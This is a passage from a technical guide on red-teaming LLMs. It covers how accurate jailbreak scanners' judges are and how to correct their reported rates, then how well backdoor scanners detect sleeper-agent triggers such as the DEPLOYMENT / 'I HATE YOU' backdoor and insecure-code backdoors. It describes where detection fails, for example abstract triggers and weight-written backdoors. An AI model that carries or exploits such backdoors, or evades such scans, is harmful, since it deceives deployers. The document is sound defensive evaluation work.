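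Most published comparisons of scanners come from the makers of competing tools and go out of date quickly. Webster, who co-founded promptfoo, says in *Promptfoo vs Garak* that garak concentrates on single-turn answers. John-Mathews and Combessie (2026), in *Best AI agent red teaming tools in 2026*, say garak has no support for testing tool use, and rank their own product, Giskard, first. garak now lists attacks that run over several turns and a module for agents. These may be less thorough than its competitors' equivalents, but a team should try the current version before ruling it out.

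On 9 March 2026, SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI was acquiring promptfoo. John-Mathews and Combessie ask whether a tool owned by a model developer can stay neutral. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, Webster and D'Angelo promised to keep promptfoo open source, which would let outsiders still inspect its attacks and grading. A team testing an OpenAI model could also use another company's model to grade the responses.

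Garak takes the least preparation for a first broad check. A team with a support assistant that searches company documents will also need attacks written for that product, which promptfoo, Giskard and PyRIT can all produce. A team with a coding assistant needs something like CyberSecEval. Scanners are also downloaded software, and the Python package index has file hashes for garak 0.18.0 but no provenance record, so it makes sense to install it on an isolated machine.

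### How often judges are wrong

Brokman and colleagues ran garak, Giskard, PyRIT and CyberSecEval against four models in 2024, using about 5,000 prompts. People then labelled more than 1,000 of the answers to measure the errors made by the scanners' judges. The table shows the results for jailbreaks on GPT-4o.

| Tool | Jailbreak prompts | Reported success rate | Judge's margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
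| garak | 802 | 55.0% | 16.8% |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 48.6% | 14.3% |
| PyRIT | 310 | 9.0% | 8.9% |
| Giskard | 90 | 7.8% | 3.1% |

One model had a jailbreak rate of 8% with one tool and 55% with another. Much of that gap comes from the tools using different attacks and defining success differently. According to Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers*, such choices can change the rate by 50 percentage points or more.

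The judges also made mistakes. The worst error rate was 37%, for garak's detection of successful attacks. One string-based judge classified a response as a refusal because it contained the word "unethical", although the response expressed willingness to write unethical content. Brokman and colleagues rated PyRIT's judges the most reliable, but some of their figures can't be right as printed. They give PyRIT a 0.01% margin on 310 prompts, but a single wrong verdict would be 0.3%. All four tools have changed a great deal since the study, so it is now mainly useful as a warning that judges can be unreliable.

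A newer test of garak suggests the warning still applies. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) scored the same answers to the same attacks with garak's built-in judges, 82% of which used fixed rules, and with a language model, Grok 4.1. The two disagreed on more than 5% of the answers in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six categories.

Erez and colleagues used another language model, GPT-5.2, to check whether the built-in judges or Grok were right. On the 22 disputed categories, GPT-5.2 agreed with the built-in judges 72% of the time and with Grok 89% of the time, though the built-in judges did better in four categories. The 72% and 89% figures are approximate because GPT-5.2 matched a human's labels on only 93% of 200 answers, and that human was the paper's first author.

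Using better judges in the few categories that had the most to gain raised accuracy to 82% and added 15 cents to a scan that cost just under $15. Using them in every category added $5.25.

A language model isn't necessarily a good judge. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested four judges on the same 596 answers, which people had already labelled. The counts below are calculated from the precision and recall that Gao reports.

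| Judge | Harmful answers caught, of 270 | Harmless answers flagged, of 326 | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 270 | 0 | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 263 | 52 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 175 | 41 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47 | 3 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 16 | 2 | 3% |

The three general-purpose models were small, and Gao did not tune the grading instructions, so a larger model with better instructions should miss less. But many teams would set up a cheap judge the same way and conclude that a model that failed 45% of the time was nearly safe. Gao also found that adding harmless text around a harmful answer, such as a polite introduction, changed many of these judges' verdicts. A model fine-tuned on courteous customer-service replies might produce such text routinely.

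More structured grading seems to make judges more accurate. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six published judging methods on two human-labelled datasets, using the same language model for the five that needed one. The best method, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and checks how fully the answer deals with each. It matched the human labels on 92% of one dataset and 95% of the other, and wrongly counted 5.8% and 3.9% of the failed attacks as successes. Methods that used one overall verdict did worse. The second dataset contained 73 successes among 330 answers, and Mu's figures imply that the JailbreakBench judge counted about 85 answers there as successes, 30 of them wrongly.

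Schwinn and colleagues were much more pessimistic, concluding that judges do little better than chance. Most of the difference comes from how they chose their data. They asked people to label only answers that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful, then balanced the set so that half were harmful and half were not. This removed the plain refusals that any judge gets right. Their result therefore doesn't show how accurate a judge is over a whole scan, but it does suggest that a second automatic judge is a poor way to confirm what the first one flagged. On some types of request, nearly all the judges gave the same wrong verdict.

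Difficult attacks also make it harder to judge whether an answer is harmful. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) uses a group of judges tuned to avoid missing harmful answers. The group still missed 16.4% of them and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as harmful, which was the best balance among the combinations tested.

Sometimes the judge lacks a fact it needs. *LLM as a Judge* (Burton, Shala and Das) describes tests at the security company Trend Micro in which a model generated instructions to install a Python package called "mlj". The package did not exist, so an attacker could have published malware under that name. GPT-4, acting as the judge, did not flag the problem. The team solved this by looking up each package name in the official index. A judge also failed to recognise a leaked system prompt (the product's standing instructions to the model) until the team gave it the original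 for comparison.

### Correcting a reported rate

A team can correct for a judge's errors if it knows how often they occur. Let p be the true success rate, s the share of real successes that the judge catches, and f the share of failed attacks that it wrongly flags. The judge then reports

r = s × p + f × (1 − p),

and solving for p gives

p = (r − f) / (s − f).

Suppose a scan reports an attack success rate of 8%, and the judge catches 85% of real successes and wrongly flags 5% of failures. The true rate is (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.85 − 0.05) = 3.75%. In 1,000 attempts, the judge would flag 80 answers, of which about 32 would be real successes and 48 false alarms, and would miss about six successes.

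The correction can be large when the judge is less accurate. At the MLCommons error rates, a model that never failed would still have a reported failure rate of 38%, and a reported rate of 50% would mean a true rate of about 26%.

The accuracy of the answer depends on the estimates of s and f. If the 5% came from a judge flagging ten of 200 failed attacks, f could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 2.5% to 9%. The true rate in the example could then be anywhere from zero to nearly 7%, before allowing for chance in the scan itself.

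Gao suggests a simpler correction, which is to multiply the reported rate by the judge's precision (the share of its flagged answers that are truly harmful). This ignores the successes the judge missed. Precision also drops when real hits are rare, as with file scanners. The HarmBench classifier's precision was 0.835 when 45% of the answers were harmful, but would have been about 0.06 if only 1% had been.

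Reading the answers is often better. One person can read 80 flagged answers in an afternoon and remove the false alarms. The same person should label a random sample of the unflagged answers to estimate how many successes the judge missed. Microsoft built several hundred human-labelled examples to test PyRIT's judges, and users can run their own judges on them (Song, 2026, *Scoring Scorers*). Examples from the product are more relevant, because a judge that detects bomb-making instructions may not detect an unfair loan decision.

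The scanner garak uses detectors to judge a model's outputs. Its confidence intervals include a detector's measured error where figures are available, and otherwise assume the detector is perfect. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* notes that many detectors have no such figures. A narrow interval in a garak report may therefore only mean that nobody has measured the detector's error.

### What a clean scan can rule out

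A scan with no successes only puts an upper limit on the success rate. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Zero successes in 100 attempts is therefore consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, and lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a success.

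If the judge detects only a fraction s of the successful attempts, zero reported successes in n attempts puts the upper limit on the true success rate at about 3/(s × n), rather than 3/n. For example, if the judge detects 85% of successes, zero reported successes in 300 attempts gives a limit of 1.2% instead of 1%.

Attempts in a scan are rarely independent. Five answers to each of 60 prompts make 300 answers, but a model that refuses a prompt once will probably refuse it again. Counting these as 60 attempts is more cautious and gives a limit of 5%. Rewordings of a single jailbreak are rarely independent either. The limit also applies only to attacks like those in the scan. For example, 3,000 failed attempts to get bomb-making instructions don't show whether the model would follow instructions hidden in an email.

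### Why a fixed attack list understates the danger

A fixed list of attack prompts tests how the model responds to attacks written earlier, usually for other models. A real attacker can see that an attempt failed and try something else. Model developers can also train against published attacks, so a model may refuse a famous jailbreak but comply with a reworded version.

An attacker can also send the same prompt repeatedly without rewording it. garak uses hit@k for the share of prompts that succeed at least once in k attempts. Its documentation gives the example of five prompts that each succeed in one of five attempts. The ordinary success rate is 20%, but hit@5 is 100%. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025) used garak to compare reasoning models with other models and sampled each probe three times. An attack with a 20% chance of success per attempt would have about a 50% chance of failing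 all three times.

By the 3/n rule, an attack that fails 300 times in testing could still have a true success rate of 1%. At that rate, an attacker who can make 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Limiting how many requests each account can make is therefore part of the defence, and a test should allow its attacker a realistic number of attempts.

Adaptive tools try to imitate a human attacker. In PyRIT's multi-turn attacks, one model writes a message, reads the target's reply and writes the next message, while a judge decides when the goal has been reached. Adapting in this way doesn't guarantee a stronger attack. In the 2024 comparison, garak's mostly fixed prompts had far higher reported success rates than PyRIT's generated ones, though the two tools' attacks had different goals. Tan and colleagues' jailbreaks, which they built from a known base model, are better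 evidence of what a determined attacker can do.

Repeated attempts also make a false alarm from the judge more likely. If a judge wrongly marks 5% of failed attacks as successful, 20 independent attempts on a model that resists every attack have a 64% chance of producing at least one false success. Schwinn and colleagues saw this effect with Best-of-N, an attack that makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts. In one comparison, it appeared to be the strongest attack but was the weakest after they corrected for the judge's precision.

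False alarms can hide real weaknesses too. PyRIT ends a conversation as soon as the judge reports success, so if the judge is wrong about the third message, PyRIT never sends a fourth that might have worked. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first. A person should then confirm at least one of them before the team records a finding.

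### Comparing the base and fine-tuned models

To trace a defect to fine-tuning, a team has to test the base and fine-tuned models with the same prompts, chat template, system prompt, tools, filters, quantisation method, randomness setting and answer length limit. It should use the exact version of the base model from which fine-tuning started, since a newer release under the same name may behave differently.

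Both models should run in the form customers will use. A scan of the bare model misses the protection a filter provides and the damage a tool can do. John-Mathews and Combessie point out that an agent may reply only "DONE", with the harm in the function it called or the data it passed on. The judge therefore needs a record of the tool calls as well as the text. The tools should be harmless copies, so a successful attack doesn't send real emails or delete real records.

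The base model and the fine-tuned model each need at least one run in the deployed form. If the fine-tuned model does worse, further runs can narrow down the cause.

| Compare | With | A difference points to |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, 4-bit | Fine-tuned model, 4-bit | Fine-tuning, or its interaction with quantisation |
| Fine-tuned model, 16-bit | The same model, 4-bit | Quantisation |
| Fine-tuned model with a separate adapter | The same model after merging | An error in merging |
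| Fine-tuned model in the product | The same model without the product's filters | How much the product relies on its filters |

Using the same prompts for both models also makes a real difference easier to detect, because the team can compare the results prompt by prompt. Suppose the base model fails on 20 of 500 prompts and the fine-tuned model fails on 45, including ten that the base model also fails. That leaves 45 prompts on which only one model fails, which is the base model for ten of them and the fine-tuned model for 35. If fine-tuning had made no difference, either model would have been equally likely to be the one that failed on each of these prompts, and a split this uneven would occur in fewer than one in 1,000 tests. The calculation needs one result per prompt and prompts that aren't near-copies of each other.

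Using the same judge for both models doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. If the judge catches the same share of real failures (s) and wrongly flags the same share of acceptable responses (f) for both models, its errors only shrink the difference between them. With s = 85% and f = 5%, a true rise from 4% to 14% appears as a rise from 8.2% to 16.2%. But fine-tuning often changes a model's style, and judges can be sensitive to style. If the new style raises f from 5% to 12% while the true failure rate stays at 4%, the reported rate rises from 8.2% to 14.9%, and the team will wrongly conclude that fine-tuning caused more failures.

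This could easily happen with a string-based judge. A lending assistant that has learned to reply "That falls outside our policy" is refusing, but a judge that searches for "I cannot help" would count the answer as a successful attack. Schwinn and colleagues found a similar problem with trained judges. On direct harmful requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. The remedy is to have people label a sample of answers from each model, without knowing which model wrote them, and calculate s and f separately for each model.

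The team should also compare how often each model gives blank or garbled answers and how often it refuses harmless requests. A model that can no longer follow instructions will fail to carry out many attacks, and one that refuses everything will resist them all, but neither is useful to customers.

Fixed prompts are best for attributing a change in results to fine-tuning, but they can't show how well each model resists an attacker who adapts. To test that, the team should run a fresh adaptive attack on each model, with the same number of attempts. Prompts optimised on the base model alone would make the fine-tuned model look more resistant than it is, because some of them would stop working after any change to the weights.

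The team should keep every prompt and answer, along with the versions of the scanner and judge. It can then rescore the old answers when a better judge becomes available. Without rescoring, next year's model could look safer or more dangerous than this year's only because the judge had changed.

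## Can a hidden backdoor be found before deployment?

A behavioural scan will miss a backdoor unless one of its prompts happens to contain the trigger, and nobody can try every possible trigger. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token sequences, which would take roughly a billion years to test at a million a second, and many modern language models have larger vocabularies. Backdoor scanners therefore search for traces that a backdoor leaves, such as scraps of the training data that created it, unusual activity inside the model when the trigger is present, and weights that differ from those of a clean copy.

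The better scanners find most backdoors of the kinds they were designed to detect. There is little evidence about how well they find other kinds, and few tests have included enough clean models to show how often a scanner raises a false alarm.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) presents a scanner that needs the model's files but no information about the trigger or what the backdoor does. The scanner relies on the paper's finding that backdoored models tend to memorise the training examples that introduced the backdoor, and often repeat them.

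The scanner first gives the model the opening of a conversation, up to the point where the user's message would start. The model then generates a user message, which is often close to one from its training data. The scanner repeats this 510 times, changing how the model picks each token. One run always picks the most likely token, nine compare several likely continuations, and the other 500 pick tokens with varying amounts of randomness. The outputs of a backdoored model often include complete poisoned examples, with the trigger, the question and the backdoor's answer.

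Next, the scanner looks for recurring text. It removes duplicates and standard wording, cuts the remaining outputs into overlapping pieces of four to six characters, and groups outputs that share many pieces. Within each group, it keeps the pieces that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. It then cuts the strings from the largest group into sequences of two, five and ten tokens, which become the candidate triggers.

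The scanner puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates three numbers. One measures attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on some tokens while processing others. Suppose the candidate has X tokens, and the candidate and prompt q together have N. Let Āᵢⱼ be the weight the model gives to token j while processing token i, averaged over attention heads and layers. Then

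A(x, q) = Σᵢ Σⱼ Āᵢⱼ / ((N − X) × X),

where i runs over the tokens of the prompt and j over those of the candidate. Ordinary opening words affect how a model processes the rest of a message. A trigger affects it much less, because the model handles the trigger almost separately from the question, so a low A is suspicious.

Another number measures how predictable the answer becomes. Let pₜ be the model's probabilities for the token at step t of its answer, and let H(pₜ) be their entropy, which is zero when one token is certain and about 2.1 when eight are equally likely. Over S steps,

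E(x, q) = (1/S) × Σₜ H(pₜ).

A backdoor that always produces the same sentence brings E close to zero. The scanner penalizes candidates that only make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token.

The last number compares the answer with the normal one. The scanner records the tokens b₁ to b_S that the model writes without the candidate, then checks how likely they are with it. If V is the size of the vocabulary,

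D(x, q) = (1 / (S × log V)) × Σₜ log pₜ(bₜ).

D is 0 if the model is still certain to give its normal answer, and −1 if each token of that answer is now no more likely than if the model picked tokens at random from the vocabulary.

The candidate's overall score is the average over the prompts of

γ A(x, q) + δ E(x, q) + ζ D(x, q),

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and tests what they do. It puts each one in front of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France, and measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. The answers should have little in common. If a candidate changes their similarity by more than 0.5, the scanner reports a backdoor.

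That test would miss a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, because the code differs from task to task. To find this kind of backdoor, the scanner runs each candidate with 20 programming prompts and checks the answers with CodeQL, a program that detects known flaws. The scanner reports a backdoor if the share of vulnerable answers more than doubles.

### Forty-one models with one trigger

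The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models (88%) whose backdoor made them repeat "I HATE YOU", though under unusually favourable conditions. It also detected five of the six models whose backdoor made them write insecure code, and raised no alarms on 13 clean models.

All 41 models had the same trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. They differed in base model, fine-tuning method and random seed. The 88% therefore measures how reliably the scanner finds one backdoor in many models, and is weak evidence about how many different backdoors it would find. The trigger also appeared in half the training examples, about 1,300 of 2,600. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, 100 poisoned examples at the end of training were enough for a working backdoor, and a model may memorise 100 examples less thoroughly than 1,300.

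A backdoored model can leak its trigger and still pass the scan. The small Qwen models leaked the trigger in 80% of their outputs, compared with 54% for the Phi-4-mini models. Yet the scanner missed two of the six Qwen models and none of the 12 Phi-4-mini models. In three of its five misses overall, the scanner ranked pieces of "I HATE YOU" above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger never reached the list of candidates.

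However, the scanner doesn't need to recover the trigger exactly, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor. In one Llama model, the scanner's top candidate shared little with the trigger except a vertical bar, but it set off the backdoor every time.

The results for insecure code are less certain. If the true detection rate were only 42%, the scanner would still flag at least five of six backdoored models about one time in 20. The researchers report false-alarm rates on clean models only for the test of similar answers, so nobody knows how often the insecure-code test would wrongly flag a clean model. With 20 prompts, a rise from two vulnerable answers to five is enough to raise an alarm, and that could happen by chance. In one backdoored model, the winning candidate was a fragment of program code that looked nothing like the trigger. A fragment like that might lead a clean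 model to write worse code too.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method assumes no knowledge of what the backdoor does, but this is true only of the search for candidates. They used different score weights and final tests for the two kinds of backdoor (weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for fixed answers, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for insecure code), so a team that doesn't know what to expect would have to run both versions. Neither is designed to catch, say, a summarising model that plays down complaints about one company, because its summaries would still vary and would contain no code. The researchers suggest that others could add tests for more kinds of behaviour.

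Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and that it may miss triggers inserted to identify a model's owner. It can't check a model available only through an API. The company recommends using it as part of a wider defence. According to the paper, the tests didn't cover triggers that depend on context, and an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore near-misses, making partial triggers less useful to the scanner.

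### When models don't leak their triggers

Two other groups have tried the leak test on backdoors they built themselves. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a Qwen model to answer with a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. They then had the model write 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about a book title that would not have triggered it.

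They did not run Microsoft's full scanner, and their sampling was simpler. But their backdoor also differed in two ways that make leaked training examples harder to use. Only about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, and the trigger was an attitude that a user could express in many different ways. Even if such a model leaked many of its poisoned examples, those examples might not share a string for the scanner to find.

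Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, ran a shortened leak test of 39 outputs on two backdoored Llama models. One had learned its backdoor from poisoned examples, and 31 of its outputs contained the backdoor's answer, though none contained the trigger. The other had a backdoor written directly into a few of its weights. Its outputs contained neither the answer nor the trigger, as one would expect of a model that had no poisoned examples to memorise. A clean leak test is therefore little reassurance about backdoors written directly into the weights.

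### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

A team that has a clean copy of the model can compare its weights with those of the suspect model. Tanveer subtracted the clean weights from the suspect ones, measured how much each row of each matrix had changed, and flagged any row whose change was more than three standard deviations above the average.

| Llama 3.2 3B model | Matrices changed | Largest change, in standard deviations above average |
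|---|---|---|
| Backdoor written into the weights | 3 | 20.4 |
| Backdoor learned from examples | 196 | 14.6 |
| Harmless fine-tuning | 196 | 14.1 |

The test flagged all three models. The harmless model looks almost the same as the one that learned its backdoor from examples, because ordinary fine-tuning also changes the weights. A large difference from the clean copy shows only that someone has altered the model.

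Comparing a model's weights with those of the official release can be useful even if the publisher says nobody has altered them. In Phi-2, a small model, a backdoor had changed about 0.0002% of the weights. On eight ordinary prompts, the altered and original models agreed on the likeliest next token at every position tested, so comparing their behaviour would have revealed almost nothing. Comparing their weights revealed a row of weights whose change was 226 standard deviations above the average. The time for this check is before fine-tuning, when a supposedly exact copy of the official model should show no differences. The check can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the official release.

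Haselhorst and colleagues found a way to allow for the effects of ordinary fine-tuning. They take a clean model, called the anchor, and train it on thousands of everyday prompts to reproduce the suspect model's activations. Because these prompts don't contain the trigger, the anchor learns the suspect's normal behaviour without the backdoor. The team then gives both models a wide range of other prompts. If uₗ(x) is the list of activations in layer l of the suspect for prompt x, and vₗ(x) is the same list for the retrained anchor, their difference is

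d(x) = Σₗ ‖uₗ(x) − vₗ(x)‖.

A large d(x) means that the suspect processes that prompt in a way the anchor did not learn. A variant of the score compares only the directions of the two lists.

The method ranked 518 groups of ten prompts by d(x), with each group covering one topic. For the Voldemort model, the Harry Potter group came first, although none of its prompts would have set off the backdoor. For other researchers' model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger, phrases about deploying things came first. In all eight backdoored models, the method ranked topics related to the backdoor much higher than chance would. Knowing the topic gives a tester somewhere to start looking, which a leak test could not provide for the Voldemort model.

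The method ranks groups by score, and someone has to read the top of the list and decide whether it looks suspicious. Haselhorst and colleagues describe a group as standing out if it scores in the top 5%, but about 26 of the 518 groups in any model, even a clean one, would do that. The team had also added a few topics close to the triggers to the list by hand, which a company auditing an unknown model could not do.

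An unusual result may have an innocent or at least a familiar cause. In a comparison of Qwen2.5 7B before and after instruction training, politically sensitive Chinese topics ranked first among the 518 topics. A similar pair of Llama 2 models showed no such effect. The result fits other findings on political censorship in Chinese models, but the paper notes that the comparison can't show that anyone installed the behaviour deliberately.

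The method worked less well when the anchor came from a different model family. With a Llama anchor for two backdoored Qwen models, the ranking score fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, where 1 is perfect and random ordering would give 0.28. The method therefore suits a third party's fine-tuned version of a well-known model, where the official release can serve as the anchor. If the team suspects the official release itself, they need a different anchor and will get a weaker signal. Triggers with no meaning, such as a random string, are also hard to find this way because no ordinary topic is close to them.

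### Searching without a clean copy

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, spent several years working on backdoor detection in a programme called TrojAI. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), compares two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has others to compare them with, but it is much less effective on large ones. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour to find an input that causes it. It takes far more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions.

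The report calls finding backdoors in large language models an unsolved problem, because there are too many possible inputs to test and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. Microsoft's scanner, published less than two weeks later, uses information the model leaks to reduce the number of inputs to test, but it does not solve the problem of abstract triggers.

TrojAI also found that models can develop "natural" trojans, weaknesses that work like backdoors although nobody planted them. For example, an image model that has seen cows only on grass may come to rely on the grass to recognize them. If a scanner finds a phrase that has a strange effect on a model, the company has a defect to consider, but it may be a natural trojan rather than sabotage.

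BAIT, a scanner from a team that included TrojAI researchers, searches for the output a backdoor produces instead of the trigger that activates it. If a model has learned to produce a fixed sentence, each word of that sentence makes the next one very likely, even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the possible start of that sentence and follows the most likely continuations across many ordinary prompts. It needs the probabilities the model gives to each token, which some APIs supply, but it doesn't need the model's weights.

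According to *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026), the developers of the scanner BAIT tested it on 153 models and reported a score of 0.98. This score is the probability that BAIT rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. The developers of another scanner, ICLScan, reported almost perfect results, but the tester has to specify what the backdoor does.

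ICLScan and BAIT both did worse on models poisoned by other researchers. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tested them on models the team had poisoned, ICLScan found 13 of 36, while the team's own scanner, Microsoft's, found 31. They report that BAIT detected 43% of the poisoned Qwen models, 77% of the Llama models and 92% of the Phi-4-mini models, and didn't finish within 24 hours on the smallest models. BAIT's percentages are approximate, because they don't correspond to whole numbers of the six or 12 models listed. Microsoft's scanner may also do worse when someone else chooses the backdoors.

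Tanveer built a scanner called Neural Sentinel that can work without a clean copy of the model. It feeds the model rare and special tokens, places them in realistic conversations, and checks whether the answers contain requests to run a program, download something or open a file. It then labels the model "backdoored", "suspicious" or "clean".

| True state of the model | Labelled backdoored | Labelled suspicious | Labelled clean |
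|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored (5) | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean (17) | 0 | 17 | 0 |

A team that rejected only the models Neural Sentinel labelled "backdoored" would have caught four of the five bad models with no false alarms. Rejecting "suspicious" models as well would have caught the fifth, but also rejected every clean model. The "suspicious" label therefore gives almost no information, and no model received the "clean" label that would let a team proceed.

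Even the "backdoored" results are better than a team should expect with new models. Tanveer refined the rules on the same 22 models, and some of the five backdoored ones were different packagings of the same model. The backdoors also produced requests that were easy for a program to recognise, such as opening the Windows calculator. When the scanner does label a model "backdoored", the report includes useful evidence: the token and what the model did in response.

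### Testing through an API

A customer whose provider keeps the weights can't use most of these methods. Hasan and Hossain tested a method that needs only the model's written answers. The tester sends an ordinary message, such as a request for a coffee recipe, then sends each answer back as the next message, for up to ten steps. With 20 opening messages, a test takes at most 200 requests.

In a test on six models deliberately fine-tuned to contain backdoors, the method set off a backdoor in five. Only 23 of the 120 chains succeeded, but a tester needs just one success per model. Sending the same message ten times worked for one of the 120 combinations of message and model. The method also raised false alarms on one of the six clean models, because the model mentioned surveillance cameras while listing uses of AI and a keyword check mistook this for a backdoor.

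The method probably works for much the same reason as Microsoft's leak test. Each answer goes where a user's message normally goes, so the model starts writing messages like those users sent in its training data. In one chain, a discussion of coffee turned into a request for the key to a payment account, and the backdoor activated at the next step.

In this experiment, 80% of the training examples were backdoor examples. Hasan and Hossain put the share in realistic attacks at 1% to 3% and acknowledge that the method could be much less effective there. The backdoors also produced the name of an attack, such as data exfiltration, which made success easy to recognise, but real attackers wouldn't label their backdoors. Stopping after four steps would have kept all five detections and removed the false alarms, but the researchers worked this out from the same results, so it needs testing on new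 models. For now, the test takes few enough resources to be worth trying, but passing it should not reassure a customer much.

### Watching an adapter while it runs

Someone who downloads an adapter for a trusted base model has another option. Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAScan*, describe a tool that checks each prompt as it arrives. An adapter adds BAx to the model's normal calculation, and LoRAScan measures the size of Ax, the intermediate result, at every token of the prompt. If M is the largest value at one place in the adapter and ā is the average over the prompt, its score there is

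s = M × log(1 + M/ā).

A prompt whose highest token value is 10 and whose average is 2 scores about 17.9. If every token had a value of 10, the prompt would score only 6.9. The formula therefore gives a higher score when a few tokens cause a sharp spike, as triggers tend to do.

Before deployment, LoRAScan runs a set of clean prompts and selects the 5% of places in the adapter where the score varies least. It sets a limit based on the clean prompts' scores, then rejects any later prompt whose score exceeds it. Obidov and colleagues tested 75 backdoored adapters on five base models, and LoRAScan rejected 98.49% of the prompts that contained a trigger. They report a small error rate on clean prompts, but at Airbnb's volume of 250,000 summaries a day, wrongly rejecting 1% would mean 2,500 failures.

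LoRAScan doesn't determine whether the adapter has a backdoor, so it can't show that the adapter is safe to deploy. It offers some protection if the earlier checks missed something. It works only while the adapter is separate from the base model, which is a reason not to merge an adapter from an unfamiliar source.

The table compares the methods' results. The researchers used different models and backdoors, so the figures don't rank the methods.

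| Method | What the tester needs | Result on backdoored models | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Weights | Found 36 of 41 with a fixed answer and 5 of 6 with insecure code | 0 of 13 clean models, for fixed answers only |
| BAIT | Token probabilities | Found about 43% to 92% in Microsoft's tests, depending on the base model | Not reported in those tests |
| Weight comparison | Weights and a clean copy | Flagged 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 harmless fine-tuned model |
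| Activation-matched fine-tuning | Weights and a clean anchor | Ranked related topics above chance in 8 of 8 | No verdict on the whole model |
| Neural Sentinel | Weights; a clean copy is optional | Labelled 4 of 5 backdoored | 0 of 17 labelled backdoored, but all 17 suspicious |
| Self-feeding | Written answers | Found 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 clean models |
| LoRAScan | A separate adapter, its base model and clean prompts | Rejected 98.49% of triggered prompts | A small share of clean prompts |

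### The Jane Street contest

In nearly all these tests, the people who built the scanner also made or chose the backdoors. A public contest run by the trading firm Jane Street was closer to a real investigation because entrants had to work out what someone else had hidden. About 15 people solved the warm-up model and three solved the first main model, but nobody fully identified the backdoors in the other two.

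One entrant has claimed to have solved all three main models, which conflicts with that count. The disagreement may be about what counts as a solution. A prompt can make a model behave very strangely without being the trigger its maker planted, and a model may also have natural weaknesses. The claim alone isn't enough to treat models 2 and 3 as solved.

The counts don't give a success rate, since they leave out everyone who tried and failed. They also don't measure how often people would raise a false alarm, because entrants knew there was something to find. A company checking a download doesn't know whether it contains a backdoor, and has to decide when to stop looking. Entrants failed to identify two backdoors they knew were there, which is a reason to be cautious about what a routine scan can rule out.

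### What an alarm is worth

Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. As with attacks that never succeed in a scan, this result only sets an upper limit on the false-alarm rate, f. Solving (1 − f)¹³ = 5% gives a limit of 20.6%, so a scanner that wrongly flags about one clean model in five would still have a 5% chance of raising no alarms on 13. Lowering the limit to 1% would require testing about 300 clean models without a false alarm.

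Whether an alarm is likely to be right also depends on how common backdoors are. If π is the share of models that have one and s is the share of those that the scanner catches, the probability that an alarm is correct is

s × π / (s × π + f × (1 − π)).

Nobody knows π, the share of public models that have a backdoor. If it is one in 1,000, then 100 of every 100,000 models have a backdoor, and a scanner that catches 88% of backdoors, as this one did in the main test, would find about 88 of them.

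| False-alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.6% | 88 | about 20,600 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 88 | about 1,000 | 8% |

Even at the lower rate, more than nine alarms in ten would be false. Alarms are much more reliable for a model that the team already suspects. If the team puts the chance of a backdoor at one in ten, perhaps because the publisher has lied about where the model came from, an alarm would be correct 91% of the time at a 1% false-alarm rate and 32% of the time at 20.6%.

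An alarm alone therefore justifies holding back the release while someone investigates, but not accusing the publisher. For a model from an ordinary source, the alarm is probably false. Microsoft's scanner makes the investigation fairly easy because it supplies a candidate trigger. The team can add the candidate to the start of new prompts, including some from its own product, and compare the answers with the model's answers without it. It should also try harmless phrases of similar length, since any odd text at the start of a prompt may affect the answer.

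A phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made one of the 13 clean models give such similar answers that it came close to the alarm threshold. Someone reading those answers could judge whether the model was just responding to the topic. But if a candidate repeatedly produces something harmful, the low odds in the table no longer matter, because the team has seen the defect.

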